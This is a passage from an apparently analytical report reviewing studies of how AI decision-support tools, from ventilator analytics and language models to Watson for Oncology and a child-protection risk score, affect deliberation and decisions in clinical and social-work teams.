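The negative values for consulting a colleague are harder to interpret. Bienefeld and colleagues describe them as a suppressing effect in both groups, although −1.92 narrowly misses the threshold. The values could also be negative because clinicians often ask several questions in a row, such as whether the patient's heartbeat was already slow when a colleague arrived. If one question tends to lead to another, other behaviours, including objections, will follow questions less often than expected by chance, even if asking a colleague doesn't discourage anyone from objecting.

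It is also unclear how much the AI mattered. Consulting the ventilator meant opening tabs and looking for patterns in the data, often while adjusting settings. The researchers coded glances at ordinary monitors separately, but their hypotheses did not cover what followed those glances. If members spoke up just as readily after looking at a heart monitor, the benefit would come from having data to point to, with or without an AI.

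Finally, the study was observational. Every team had the ventilator, and skilled teams may have known better what to do with its readings. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" might stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own. They still recommend training in speaking up, partly because a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may have no reading to prove it.

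### When a colleague supports the AI's bad advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that recommended treatments, some of them dangerous. The 38 intensive care physicians came one at a time to a simulation centre in London. Each saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers, so the study shows how individual physicians respond to a scripted colleague rather than how a team deliberates.

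For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure. The physician then saw the AI's recommended doses, could revise their own, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

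Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues report in their summary that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes cases in which the physician did not stop the AI and only asked for a senior opinion. They assume that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice, which is plausible, but no senior doctor took part in the study.

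Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, 57% after an unsafe one and 36% after a safe one. Juniors asked for one much more often than seniors (70% compared with 28%), and the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. Unsafe advice can therefore lead to a discussion that might correct it, if a more experienced colleague is available.

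In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision to stop the AI or let it proceed. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. With so few physicians, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18% (the author's calculation).

This is a mild test of conformity because physicians usually have more authority than nurses, and scripted replies cannot address a physician's particular objection. A senior doctor who supported the AI might have persuaded more people. Nobody switched the other way, from accepting the unsafe treatment to stopping it, but few physicians had accepted unsafe treatments. On a real ward, a nurse might be the first to object to the AI. Intensive care nurses usually adjust these drugs themselves to reach the doctor's target, so many would recognise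 an extreme dose.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half of the physicians looked. When the AI's advice was unsafe, they looked more at its screen, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have judged the doses mainly against what they already knew. US regulators want clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but having explanations available did not lead these physicians to consult them more when the advice was unsafe.

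### Reading in place of talking

Software can also change a discussion by taking up the team's attention. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) randomly assigned eight teams of final-year Finnish medical students to work with or without ChatGPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model. The 41 students had chosen their own teams at the start of the year. Each team worked through 18 trauma tasks, such as recognising a collapsed lung or placing a chest tube, and the students with the model could ask it anything on a laptop.

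Teams with the model talked less. Observers noted that the students often turned to the laptop or read its output in silence, and that they left decisions to the model without enough discussion or checking. They did not take longer overall, apparently because they consulted the model instead of talking to each other. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that people in teams with an AI limited themselves to brief exchanges about the task.

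A facilitator rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5. The four teams without the model all scored 5, while those with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the facilitator knew which teams had the model. The rating was also based partly on how many members spoke, so it is not fully independent of the observation that teams with the model talked less.

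The answers give some independent evidence. Teams without the model completed 67 of their 72 tasks correctly, and teams with it 60 of 72 (the author's count; p = 0.06 in the paper's own comparison). All eight teams were right on 14 of the 18 tasks, so the difference comes from the other four:

| Task | Correct teams without the model | Correct teams with the model |
|---|---|---|
| List the contents of each muscle compartment in the lower leg | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
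| Describe how to fix a broken shinbone with a nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rank the common complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Four separate teams using the model failed the same three tasks, which looks like the shared error that theorists worry about, but the researchers did not keep the model's answers, so nobody knows whether it misled the students. The model made several factual mistakes in Finnish, the language used to question it, but some of the teams without it also failed two of the same tasks. A newer model would probably have given better answers, but students might still have read them in silence.

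Experienced doctors can find a chatbot distracting too. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), 12 Italian specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 that had the latest treatment guidelines and could do calculations.

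The chatbot's answers reflected the guidelines, but they were long and took little account of the situation. The specialists had to pick out the useful parts and check them while treating the child. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. These doctors had helped to write Italy's own guidelines for the condition, so they had less to gain from the chatbot than most doctors would. Every team had the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and the published results cover the leaders' experience more than what their colleagues said.

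A randomised trial of a very different system had a better result. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork* (Cheng, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 teams in Canada and Switzerland treating a simulated child whose heart had stopped. Nine teams used the augmented reality system, and in the other nine the leader had a standard pocket card with the resuscitation protocol. Each team had three participants (a leader, a nurse preparing drugs and a nurse keeping records) and three actors.

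The nurse keeping records used a tablet to enter what the team had done, and the system worked out the next steps. The leader and the other nurse wore headsets that projected role-specific information into their field of view, such as timers for the leader and drug doses for the nurse. Everyone could see the protocol, current tasks and completed treatments on a large screen.

Trained raters watched the videos and gave teams with the system an average teamwork score of 39.2 out of 54, versus 35.8 for teams without it (difference 3.4, 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.9). Leadership scores were almost identical. Leaders with the system also reported a lower workload, and teams whose leaders reported less mental effort tended to have better teamwork scores (r = −0.5). The raters could see which teams had the system. Four of the nine leaders who used it were resuscitation instructors, versus one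 of the nine who didn't, and this may have contributed to the difference.

The two randomised studies differ in too many ways to show why one system seemed to help and the other did not. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues' system displayed information without anyone having to type a question and read a long reply. The tasks also differed. Resuscitation teams follow an agreed protocol and mainly need to coordinate, so a screen that reminds everyone of the next step replaces little deliberation. A cancer team choosing between surgery and palliative care has more to discuss.

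Less talk is not necessarily worse, either. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of human-AI teams in several fields, concludes that their success depends less on the amount of communication than on its timing and structure. Crews operating remotely piloted aircraft, for example, performed better when members kept to a stable pattern of who communicated with whom. Counting words would not reveal timing or structure, just as counting how often people spoke up would not have revealed the sequences that Bienefeld and colleagues found.

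A tool can also prompt discussion without supplying an answer. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (2025) describes one for cardiac arrests, which helps the team share information and reflect together on why the heart stopped. Observers followed teams using it in ten real resuscitations in an emergency department, and all ten teams discussed possible causes. The study had no comparison group without the aid, so some teams might have discussed causes anyway.

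### Four cancer teams and a mortality model

Only one of these simulations recreated the cancer meetings described at the start of this report. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) ran four simulated meetings at each of four hospitals. The 28 participants were 19 surgeons, three oncologists, three radiologists, two pathologists and a nuclear medicine specialist. They met in their usual rooms and discussed 24 past patients from another hospital. In five of the 16 meetings, a researcher stood in for an absent specialist.

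The AID-SIM-2 study tested AID-SURG, a risk score that the researchers had developed and already used with real patients. It estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery and assigns the patient to one of four groups: A (below 1%), B (1% to 5%), C (5% to 15%) or D (above 15%). Each group has a matching plan for preparing the patient for surgery (prehabilitation), which can include exercise and better nutrition. AID-SURG does not recommend whether to operate.

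The researchers also tested an application that displays the patient's details in a fixed layout. They divided the patients into four sets of six, which they rotated so that each set met every kind of support, each time at a different hospital:

| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Usual notes | Notes and model | Application | Application and model |
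| Set 2 | Application and model | Usual notes | Notes and model | Application |
| Set 3 | Application | Application and model | Usual notes | Notes and model |
| Set 4 | Notes and model | Application | Application and model | Usual notes |

With this rotation, no team discussed the same patient twice. The drawback is that comparing how a patient fared with and without the model also means comparing different hospitals. The teams also seem to have used the four kinds of support in the same order, starting with the usual notes and ending with the application and model together, so they had more practice by the time they used both.

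For each patient, the team recorded a treatment and its own choice of risk group. Bräuner and colleagues report that teams and model put similar shares of patients in each group, which can hide disagreement about individuals. They also list all 96 decisions. By this author's count, the team chose the model's group in 77 of them (80%) and the group next to it in the other 19.

Teams agreed with the model slightly less often when they could see its answer (36 of 48 decisions, 75%) than when they could not (41 of 48, 85%). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, but if teams had simply copied the model, they should have agreed with it more often when they could see its answer. Instead, they departed from it in a quarter of those decisions.

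The teams were also willing to judge a patient less at risk than the model did. They rated patients the model had labelled D as C in 6 of 16 decisions when they could see the label and in 3 of 16 when they could not, although some participants feared that a D label would discourage surgery. These numbers are too small to prove that teams resist a high-risk label, but there is no sign that teams accept it automatically.

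The four hospitals' teams differed more on treatment than on risk group. All four recorded the same treatment for only seven of the 24 patients. For one high-risk patient, one team recommended surgery if the patient was fit enough, another palliative care, a third either of these, and the fourth radiation.

Some of this variation seems to come from local habits. For two patients in group C, hospitals A and B chose to remove the right side of the colon, while C and D chose immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour. Each hospital made the same choice for both patients, despite having different decision support each time. All four agreed with the model about both patients' risk. Clinicians can therefore accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about treatment, especially when the estimate doesn't help predict whether one of the options would work.

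### "But she is bleeding!"

In one AID-SIM-2 discussion, a surgeon changed the team's direction by exclaiming, "But she is bleeding!" The patient had a tumour at the start of the colon that bled continuously, and she needed repeated blood transfusions. She was in group D because of her other illnesses, limited physical capacity and low haemoglobin, and many members of the team had questioned whether to operate on her.

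Everyone could see that the patient was bleeding, but the surgeon explained how the facts were connected, and most of the team changed their minds. The tumour had caused her low blood count, which had probably made her weak, so surgery could remove a cause of the risk that counted against operating. The model had treated these values as separate signs of danger.

Bräuner and colleagues use this example to illustrate what the model can miss, but the algorithm may not have misled the team before someone spoke up. A colleague later recalled that the discussion happened in "the first simulation". If the meetings followed the listed order, the team had only the usual notes at that point, with no risk score on display, and may have reached the same cautious view by themselves. In that case, the example is more useful for understanding how a group can fix on a patient's overall risk than for understanding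 the software.

A surgeon made the remark, in a meeting where most participants were surgeons. A nurse or junior doctor might have found it harder to interrupt. The researchers did not systematically code who spoke, who objected or what changed people's minds, so there is no way to tell how often people interrupted like this or whether they did so less often with the model on display.

### Less variation, and fear of dependence

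After the last meeting at each hospital, the lead researcher interviewed team members, ten surgeons and two oncologists in all. They all saw standardisation as the main advantage of the tools. One said that decisions may be completely different depending on who attends. Another could name colleagues who prescribed too much prehabilitation and others who prescribed too little, and thought that a standard approach would commit them all. At the time, surgeons who were interested in prehabilitation mostly arranged it after the meeting.

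Software could lead a team to agree on prehabilitation together in its meeting, instead of leaving it to individuals as before. The published decisions mostly list operations and other treatments, though, so they can't show whether prehabilitation became more consistent.

Participants also hoped for less emotional discussions. One complained about colleagues who feel sorry for a patient and mention his holiday home in Provence, and another called emotions "just noise" during a meeting. Their objection is fair if sympathy leads doctors to promise a patient something they cannot deliver, but a holiday home may also indicate what the patient wants to be well enough to do. Observers in the London cancer meetings used a scoring sheet that included a patient's social circumstances and wishes among the information the team should discuss. A fixed layout could leave these out.

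Participants mainly feared growing dependence on the model. One thought that people who use a system every day may question it less, and another worried that patients would miss out on surgery because teams were too concerned about risk. Several insisted on the freedom to disagree with the model. One wanted to see which factors raised a patient's risk, because doctors can treat anaemia but not old age. Such an explanation might have helped the team with the bleeding patient by drawing attention to the part of her risk that surgery could reduce.

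Many surgeons also believed that they agreed with the model and their colleagues did not, which cannot be true of all of them. If each member of a team expects the software to correct someone else, they may all welcome it without expecting to change their own minds.

In questionnaires, 24 participants gave the application combined with the model a median rating of 6 out of 7 for improving clinical discussion. This rating reflects their impressions rather than a measurement of the discussion. The interviewer had also trained the participants and run the simulations, which may have made criticism awkward, and people who disliked the tools may have been less willing to take part. Veeva's *the aidpro crc trial* describes a randomised trial in eight Danish hospitals that will compare AI-assisted risk assessment with surgeons' own and includes a substudy of how much the suggested treatment plans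 vary.

### From the simulation room to the hospital

Simulations are well suited to testing errors because researchers can plant a dangerous recommendation and let a team follow it. They can also repeat a case exactly. But participants may behave differently when no patient can die. Bräuner and colleagues suspect that people in a simulation are more exploratory and less critical of a tool. A simulation could also make participants more critical. Festor and colleagues gave physicians as much time as they needed and told them that the AI had not yet been tested in practice, which may have put them on guard.

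Working relationships are hard to reproduce in a simulation. The Swiss intensive care staff came from the same institute and some knew each other, but no team had worked together before, so members had no settled habits about who speaks and who defers. Forming teams randomly makes comparisons fairer but probably weakens some of the social pressures that keep people quiet. The cancer teams were real colleagues, but they held only a few simulated meetings, and the dependence their members feared would take months of routine use to develop.

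Researchers also lack good ways to measure how teams work with AI. Shaikh and Eppich point out that the standard rating scales for teamwork, including the one Cheng and colleagues used, predate the use of AI in clinical teams. These scales do not assess whether members trust the software to the right degree, get useful information from it, or override it for good reasons. A team could score well for communicating smoothly while carrying out a bad recommendation.

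Coding what people say gives a more detailed picture but takes a lot of work, which may be why so few studies do it. Language models could reduce that work. In *Generative AI in simulation debriefings* (2026), experts in simulation training found that AI-generated reports on teamwork included relevant details and quotations that the experts would probably have missed. Such reports can still get the context wrong, so a researcher would need to check a sample against the recordings. It would also be unwise to use the same model to advise the team and to assess how well the team handled its advice.

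These methods would allow a more decisive experiment. Researchers could randomly assign experienced teams to receive a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, and ask each member for a private opinion before the suggestion appears and again after the discussion. Recordings would show who raised an objection and whether anyone answered it. The experiment would distinguish members who followed the software before anyone spoke from those whom colleagues persuaded, and show how often one member's doubt keeps the team from making an error.

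Even a clear result from a simulation would not show whether teams behave the same way on the ward. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees from simulations into hospitals that use AI, because no one yet knows whether practice in overriding a simulated system helps people override a real one.

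## Studies of real cancer meetings and other working teams

Most research on AI and working cancer teams compares software recommendations with decisions a team has already made. The team never sees the output, so these studies cannot show how it would affect a discussion. In a few hospitals, researchers have shown teams the output, usually after the team had decided. One large experiment outside medicine gave teams a risk score while they were still talking.

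### Agreement with past decisions

To measure concordance, researchers usually give the software written summaries of patients whom the team has already discussed. Reported agreement is commonly 70% to 90%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025). Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 studies in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* and found about 73% agreement for both early and advanced cancers. Agreement was around 84% for lung cancer but only about half for stomach cancer. They excluded studies of how software influences a team's actions.

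*Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.0's decisions with those of a multidisciplinary team at a hospital in Athens. Researchers gave the model summaries of 599 patients with cancer of the cervix, womb, ovary or vulva and told it to follow European guidelines. It agreed with the team about the cancer's stage in 77.0% of cases, and disagreed about chemotherapy in 8.2% and about targeted drugs in 6.8%. Disagreement about treatment was more likely when the cancer had come back (odds ratio 2.79, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 5.12).

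These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers counted only major disagreements, such as surgery versus chemoradiation, and ignored differences in drugs, the number of chemotherapy cycles or follow-up. They also say they compared stages only for the 356 newly diagnosed patients, but they calculated the 77.0% from all 599, so the true figure is uncertain.

Chance accounts for much of the agreement as well. If few patients need targeted drugs, a program that never recommends them will usually agree with the team. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

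κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For targeted and hormonal drugs, observed agreement was 93.2% and κ was 0.56. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 85% agreement (this report's calculation), so the model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

Even a perfect score for matching teams' decisions would not measure how the teams deliberated. One team might debate a patient for ten minutes and change its plan after a nurse explains how frail the patient is, while another accepts a surgeon's proposal in thirty seconds and records the same plan. Software that recommends this plan would match both teams equally well.

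High agreement also doesn't show that a tool is sound, because the tool may just be repeating the team's habits. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, the AI matched 25 of a lung cancer team's 26 decisions to operate but only one of the team's four decisions to use radiotherapy alone. If the team had been operating too readily, the high agreement about surgery would mean that the AI was recommending it too readily as well.

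Software sometimes agrees with a cancer team because researchers have given it the team's most important judgement. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, describe a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The model's agreement with the team rose from 66.7% to 93.3% when the researchers told it whether surgeons could potentially remove the tumours, which is a large part of what the specialists meet to decide.

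Comparing both sets of recommendations with an independent standard is more informative. In another study that Nikitaras and colleagues review, ChatGPT-4 and a bowel cancer team gave recommendations for 100 patients. When the two substantially disagreed before treatment, the team's recommendation followed the German guideline in 94.1% of cases. When they partly disagreed, both recommendations followed it in 70% of cases, so disagreement did not always mean that one recommendation was wrong.

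The team may also know something that the software does not. The pilot study *The role of artificial intelligence in postoperative clinical decision-making for pancreatic cancer* points out that experienced pathologists can notice patterns under the microscope that standard reports omit. Studying current patients instead of past ones doesn't solve this problem. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study in Hyderabad in which a team and ChatGPT assessed 106 cases in parallel. Blinding keeps the team from copying the software, but it also prevents the software from affecting the discussion.

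### Watson for Oncology

Of the 31 studies that Oehring and colleagues reviewed, 23 examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, in commercial use from 2015. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, helped develop the system, which labelled treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. IBM promoted Watson's ability to digest huge amounts of data, but its recommendations came entirely from training by human overseers, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

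Agreement with Watson therefore partly measured how closely a hospital's practice resembled New York's. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* (Martin, Kristeleit and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates ranging from 20.2% for older colon cancer patients at a Korean hospital to 98% for one group of breast cancer patients in India.

A study at Manipal Hospitals in India shows how the method of comparison can raise agreement between Watson and a tumour board. IBM reported that Watson agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions. According to The Hospitalist, the board later reassessed the cases on which they had disagreed, without knowing Watson's advice. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reported final agreement of 90% for the 638 breast cancer patients.

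Some of the board's decisions probably changed because new treatments had become available. But the board reassessed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could not fall. Reassessing the other cases might have produced some new disagreements. The researchers also counted a match if the board's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories.

COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology companies, describes another study in India, in which a tumour board did see Watson's recommendation and the evidence for it after making each decision. The board discussed 1,000 cases of breast, lung and bowel cancer between 2016 and 2018 and changed its decision in 136 of them (13.6%). Members attributed 55% of these changes to recent evidence for a newer treatment, 30% to a better personalised alternative and 15% to new insights from patient data and clinical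 experience.

These were real discussions, and the reasons suggest that Watson sometimes brought in information the board had lacked. But a team may change some of its decisions whenever it reconsiders them, so the researchers would have needed a comparison group of cases that the board reconsidered without Watson to isolate its contribution. The changed decisions were also not necessarily better.

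Despite its reputation, Watson did not become a lasting business for IBM, which sold the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022.

### What teams changed after seeing the output

Watson had much less influence in London. Martin and colleagues looked for ways to shorten the breast cancer meeting at Guy's Cancer Centre. English guidance allows a hospital to list some patients without discussing them if a standard treatment meets their needs and a suitable person or small group has checked the case. The researchers formed two such groups, each with an oncologist and a surgeon. Both pairs chose treatments for the same 213 past patients, then saw Watson's options and could revise their decisions.

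One pair changed its decision in one case and the other in three. IBM had helped to pay for data entry and several of the researchers had worked for the company, so hostility to the product is unlikely to explain why so few decisions changed. Watson may have had little to add for early breast cancer, where guidelines cover many of the choices. It also suggested some American treatments that the hospital did not use.

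The study also gives a rough idea of what a larger group can add. All four clinicians later agreed on a best treatment for each patient, knowing Watson's options and the original decision of the hospital's full team. One pair had chosen the same specific treatment, such as which operation or drugs to use, in 93% of cases, and the other pair in only 82%. In the remaining 18%, the second pair's members later agreed on a different treatment with their two colleagues. The extra information may explain part of this difference, but Martin and colleagues warn that leaving such choices to two people could cause unacceptable variation.

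In a German study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, in a real head and neck cancer meeting. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that patients' data would not leave the hospital. Before the meeting, they received the referral forms of 17 patients. Members didn't know which cases the models had processed until they had reached a decision. They then saw and discussed both recommendations.

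The ethics committee had required this order so that the models would not steer the team. Under its rules, the team could change its recommendation only if a model's output revealed something that members had overlooked or misjudged. The team made one such change, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma's output identified an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

Members also rated the models' answers anonymously. They judged the answers potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for Gemma (25 of 93) and 17% for gpt-oss (14 of 83). Several people rated each answer, so 27% is not the share of Gemma's recommendations that were dangerous. In some cases, members disagreed considerably about the quality of the same answer.

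Several of the errors were basic. The models sometimes mistook a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour, or ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents. For five patients, gpt-oss made any further recommendation conditional on a PET-CT scan. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The models' answers were also too long, with a median of 105 words for gpt-oss and 256 for Gemma, compared with 20 for the team's recommendations. Discussing the models' answers took a few minutes per case, about as long as many cancer teams spend discussing a patient in total.

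In 30% of ratings for Gemma and 23% for gpt-oss, members thought the information could improve the team's decision, yet only one of the 17 decisions changed. Members may have rated the answers generously. The committee's strict rule, or reluctance to reopen a settled case, may also have prevented changes that some members would have supported.

Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study by Perez and colleagues (2026) that used a language model during live discussions of patients with various cancers. The model's input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%.

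| Team | When it saw the output | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Indian tumour board with Watson, 1,000 cases | After deciding | 13.6% |
| Two London pairs with Watson, 213 cases each | After deciding | 0.5% and 1.4% |
| German head and neck team with two language models, 17 cases | After deciding | 5.9% |
| General oncology tumour boards with a language model | During the discussion | 10.3% refined, 3.4% replaced |

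The differences between these percentages are hard to interpret because the tools, cancers and definitions of a change varied. The German figure comes from a single case, and the true rate could be as high as 29%. When a team decides first, the percentage measures how useful the software is as a final check. It doesn't show whether someone would have held back an objection if the recommendation had been on the screen from the start.

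### Software in routine care

Hospitals that routinely use decision-support software can measure its effect on treatment and patients, but not always on what teams say. An early example is OncoDoc2, a French system for breast cancer meetings. *Pros and cons of streamlining and use of computerised clinical decision support* (Walraven, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of decisions following the guideline rose from 73% to 93% after OncoDoc2 was introduced. This was an improvement if the guideline suited those patients. But members might have reached these decisions by discussing the guideline more carefully or by discussing the patient less.

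The Danish mortality model AID-SURG, which cancer teams tried out in the AID-SIM-2 simulations, has also guided the care of real patients. Its developers trained it on the records of 18,403 people who had bowel cancer surgery, tested it on 806 others and then used it for 194, who received the package of care for their risk group before and after surgery. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, and Nikitaras and colleagues summarise them:

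| Outcome | Standard care | Care guided by AID-SURG |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

The difference is about one fewer severe complication for every 11 patients. Fewer patients also had to return to hospital, and the new approach could free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025).

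The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two kinds of care, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the results. The packages might also have worked as well without the model, if surgeons had judged risk themselves and given high-risk patients the same exercise and nutrition programmes. The study evaluated the whole programme of care and did not examine how a team used the score in its meeting, so it provides no evidence about deliberation.

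The Danish randomised trial mentioned earlier should settle whether the model contributed to the benefit in the earlier study. It began in October 2025 and plans to include 1,200 patients, according to Tundra Space's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer*. The two groups will differ only in who or what assesses their risk, according to Veeva. If both do equally well, the earlier benefit probably came from the packages of care.

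### A risk score in child-protection meetings

The best evidence on teams that discuss cases with an algorithm comes from social work. In *Better Together?* (2026), a field experiment unrelated to the volunteer study of the same name, Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children whom teachers, police officers and others had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county met to decide which families to investigate.

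Each team first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up each child's score, which rated the predicted risk of placement in foster care within two years from 1 to 20. The screen showed no score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Members could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

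The algorithm relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and had no access to the new allegation, and the social workers knew this. They could have looked up nearly all of the same history themselves, so the score mostly saved them from searching old records and piecing them together.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though the true effect could be anywhere from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase (the author's calculation from the published standard error). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

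The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate. They did not do it by investigating more families or simply those with high scores. With the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also tended to come to less harm later, although that result was only marginally significant.

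Grimon and Mills studied the teams' notes to see how the discussions had changed. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). Discussions did not become significantly longer. Grimon and Mills think that having a summary of the history freed members to consider what was different this time.

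The change in the notes was small. A language model that analysed them was only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had the score (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Notes also don't show everything about a conversation, such as who disagreed or whether a junior member kept quiet after hearing a high score.

Nearly all of the benefit came from complex cases. Access to the score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and made no difference in the other cases. Results were similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes, which is far longer than most cancer teams spend on a patient.

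It is uncertain how well these results apply to medicine, because the social workers were deciding whom to visit, while a cancer team usually chooses among treatments for someone who will receive care anyway. The experiment also had no social workers deciding alone, so it can't show whether group discussion made the score more useful. Still, Grimon and Mills measured outcomes for children after real discussions, which none of the concordance studies did for patients. The score resembles the ventilator data in the Swiss simulations because the team had to interpret it and decide what to do.

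### Should simple cases skip the meeting?

If software handles simple cases, a team could spend more time on difficult ones. Martin and colleagues used their London data to build a rule for choosing which breast cancer patients could skip the meeting and have Watson suggest their treatment plan. The rule selects all patients with stage 1 cancer. It also selects patients under 50 with stage 2 or 3 cancer if the tumour has high levels of HER2, a protein that helps it grow, or if it has neither high HER2 nor oestrogen receptors.

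The rule covered about 40% of the patients, and Watson's plan matched the four clinicians' consensus for all of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built and tested the rule on the same patients and counted Watson as agreeing where they thought it could be adapted to British practice. Even if they had chosen the rule in advance, finding no errors in about 86 patients would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4% (the author's calculation).

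A case can be complex even when there is agreement about the plan. A 35-year-old woman with stage 3 cancer may need a standard combination of treatments but also have to decide about having children or joining a clinical trial. The comparison with Watson covered surgery, chemotherapy, hormone treatment and radiotherapy, so it would have missed these questions.

The rule also depends on knowing the stage of the cancer, which the meeting sometimes has to establish. In the lung cancer study described earlier, the AI was correct in 30 of 33 cases when the summary included the stage and in 9 of 19 when it did not. If a radiologist would have corrected the stage at the meeting, a patient whose case skips it could get the wrong treatment even though the software followed its instructions.

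Doctors disagree about whether anyone can identify simple cases in advance. Walraven, Verhoeven and colleagues interviewed 35 Dutch specialists and residents in 2018 and 2019. All of them wanted meetings to change, but while 20 mainly favoured discussing only selected patients, 14 mainly opposed it. One pathologist said cases that look straightforward regularly turn out to have "a twist that makes the case complex." Others saw no value in discussing a patient whose diagnosis and treatment were clear.

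None of the people interviewed had used decision-support software in their meetings. Some expected it to make treatment more consistent, while others feared that an automatic recommendation would limit their freedom to depart from it. The researchers did not interview specialist nurses, who may be more likely to know when a patient's circumstances make a standard treatment unsuitable.

Skipping simple cases may also save less time than expected. Martin and colleagues caution that 40% fewer cases may not mean 40% less time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital has 40 simple cases that take one minute each to discuss and 60 complex cases that take four. Skipping the simple cases saves only 40 of the 280 minutes, enough to give each complex case another 40 seconds. The hospital could instead use the saving to hold shorter meetings.

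In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) say their main idea is that AI might replace the tumour board. They note that many ordinary hospitals have no regular board. In those hospitals, software might do better than a single doctor working from complicated guidelines. In a hospital that already has a working team, the software would have to be better than the team's discussion.

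On this evidence, a hospital has more reason to use software to find cases that need extra discussion than to remove cases from the meeting. The review *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* describes an experimental assistant for cervical cancer that flags cases in which different diagnostic methods disagree. In the child-protection experiment, the benefit was greatest in difficult cases, and every family still got a discussion.

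Some of the Dutch doctors suggested keeping simple cases on the list for a brief check. This takes little time and lets a nurse or radiologist ask for a full discussion. Before removing any cases entirely, a hospital could keep discussing every patient for a few months, record which ones its rule would have excluded, and count how often the team changes those patients' plans.

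## Do clinicians who see the same suggestion decide and err alike?

Doctors who use the same software may come to treat similar patients alike, agree more often about the same patient, or make the same mistakes. These changes can happen together, but they affect patients differently, so researchers need to measure them separately.

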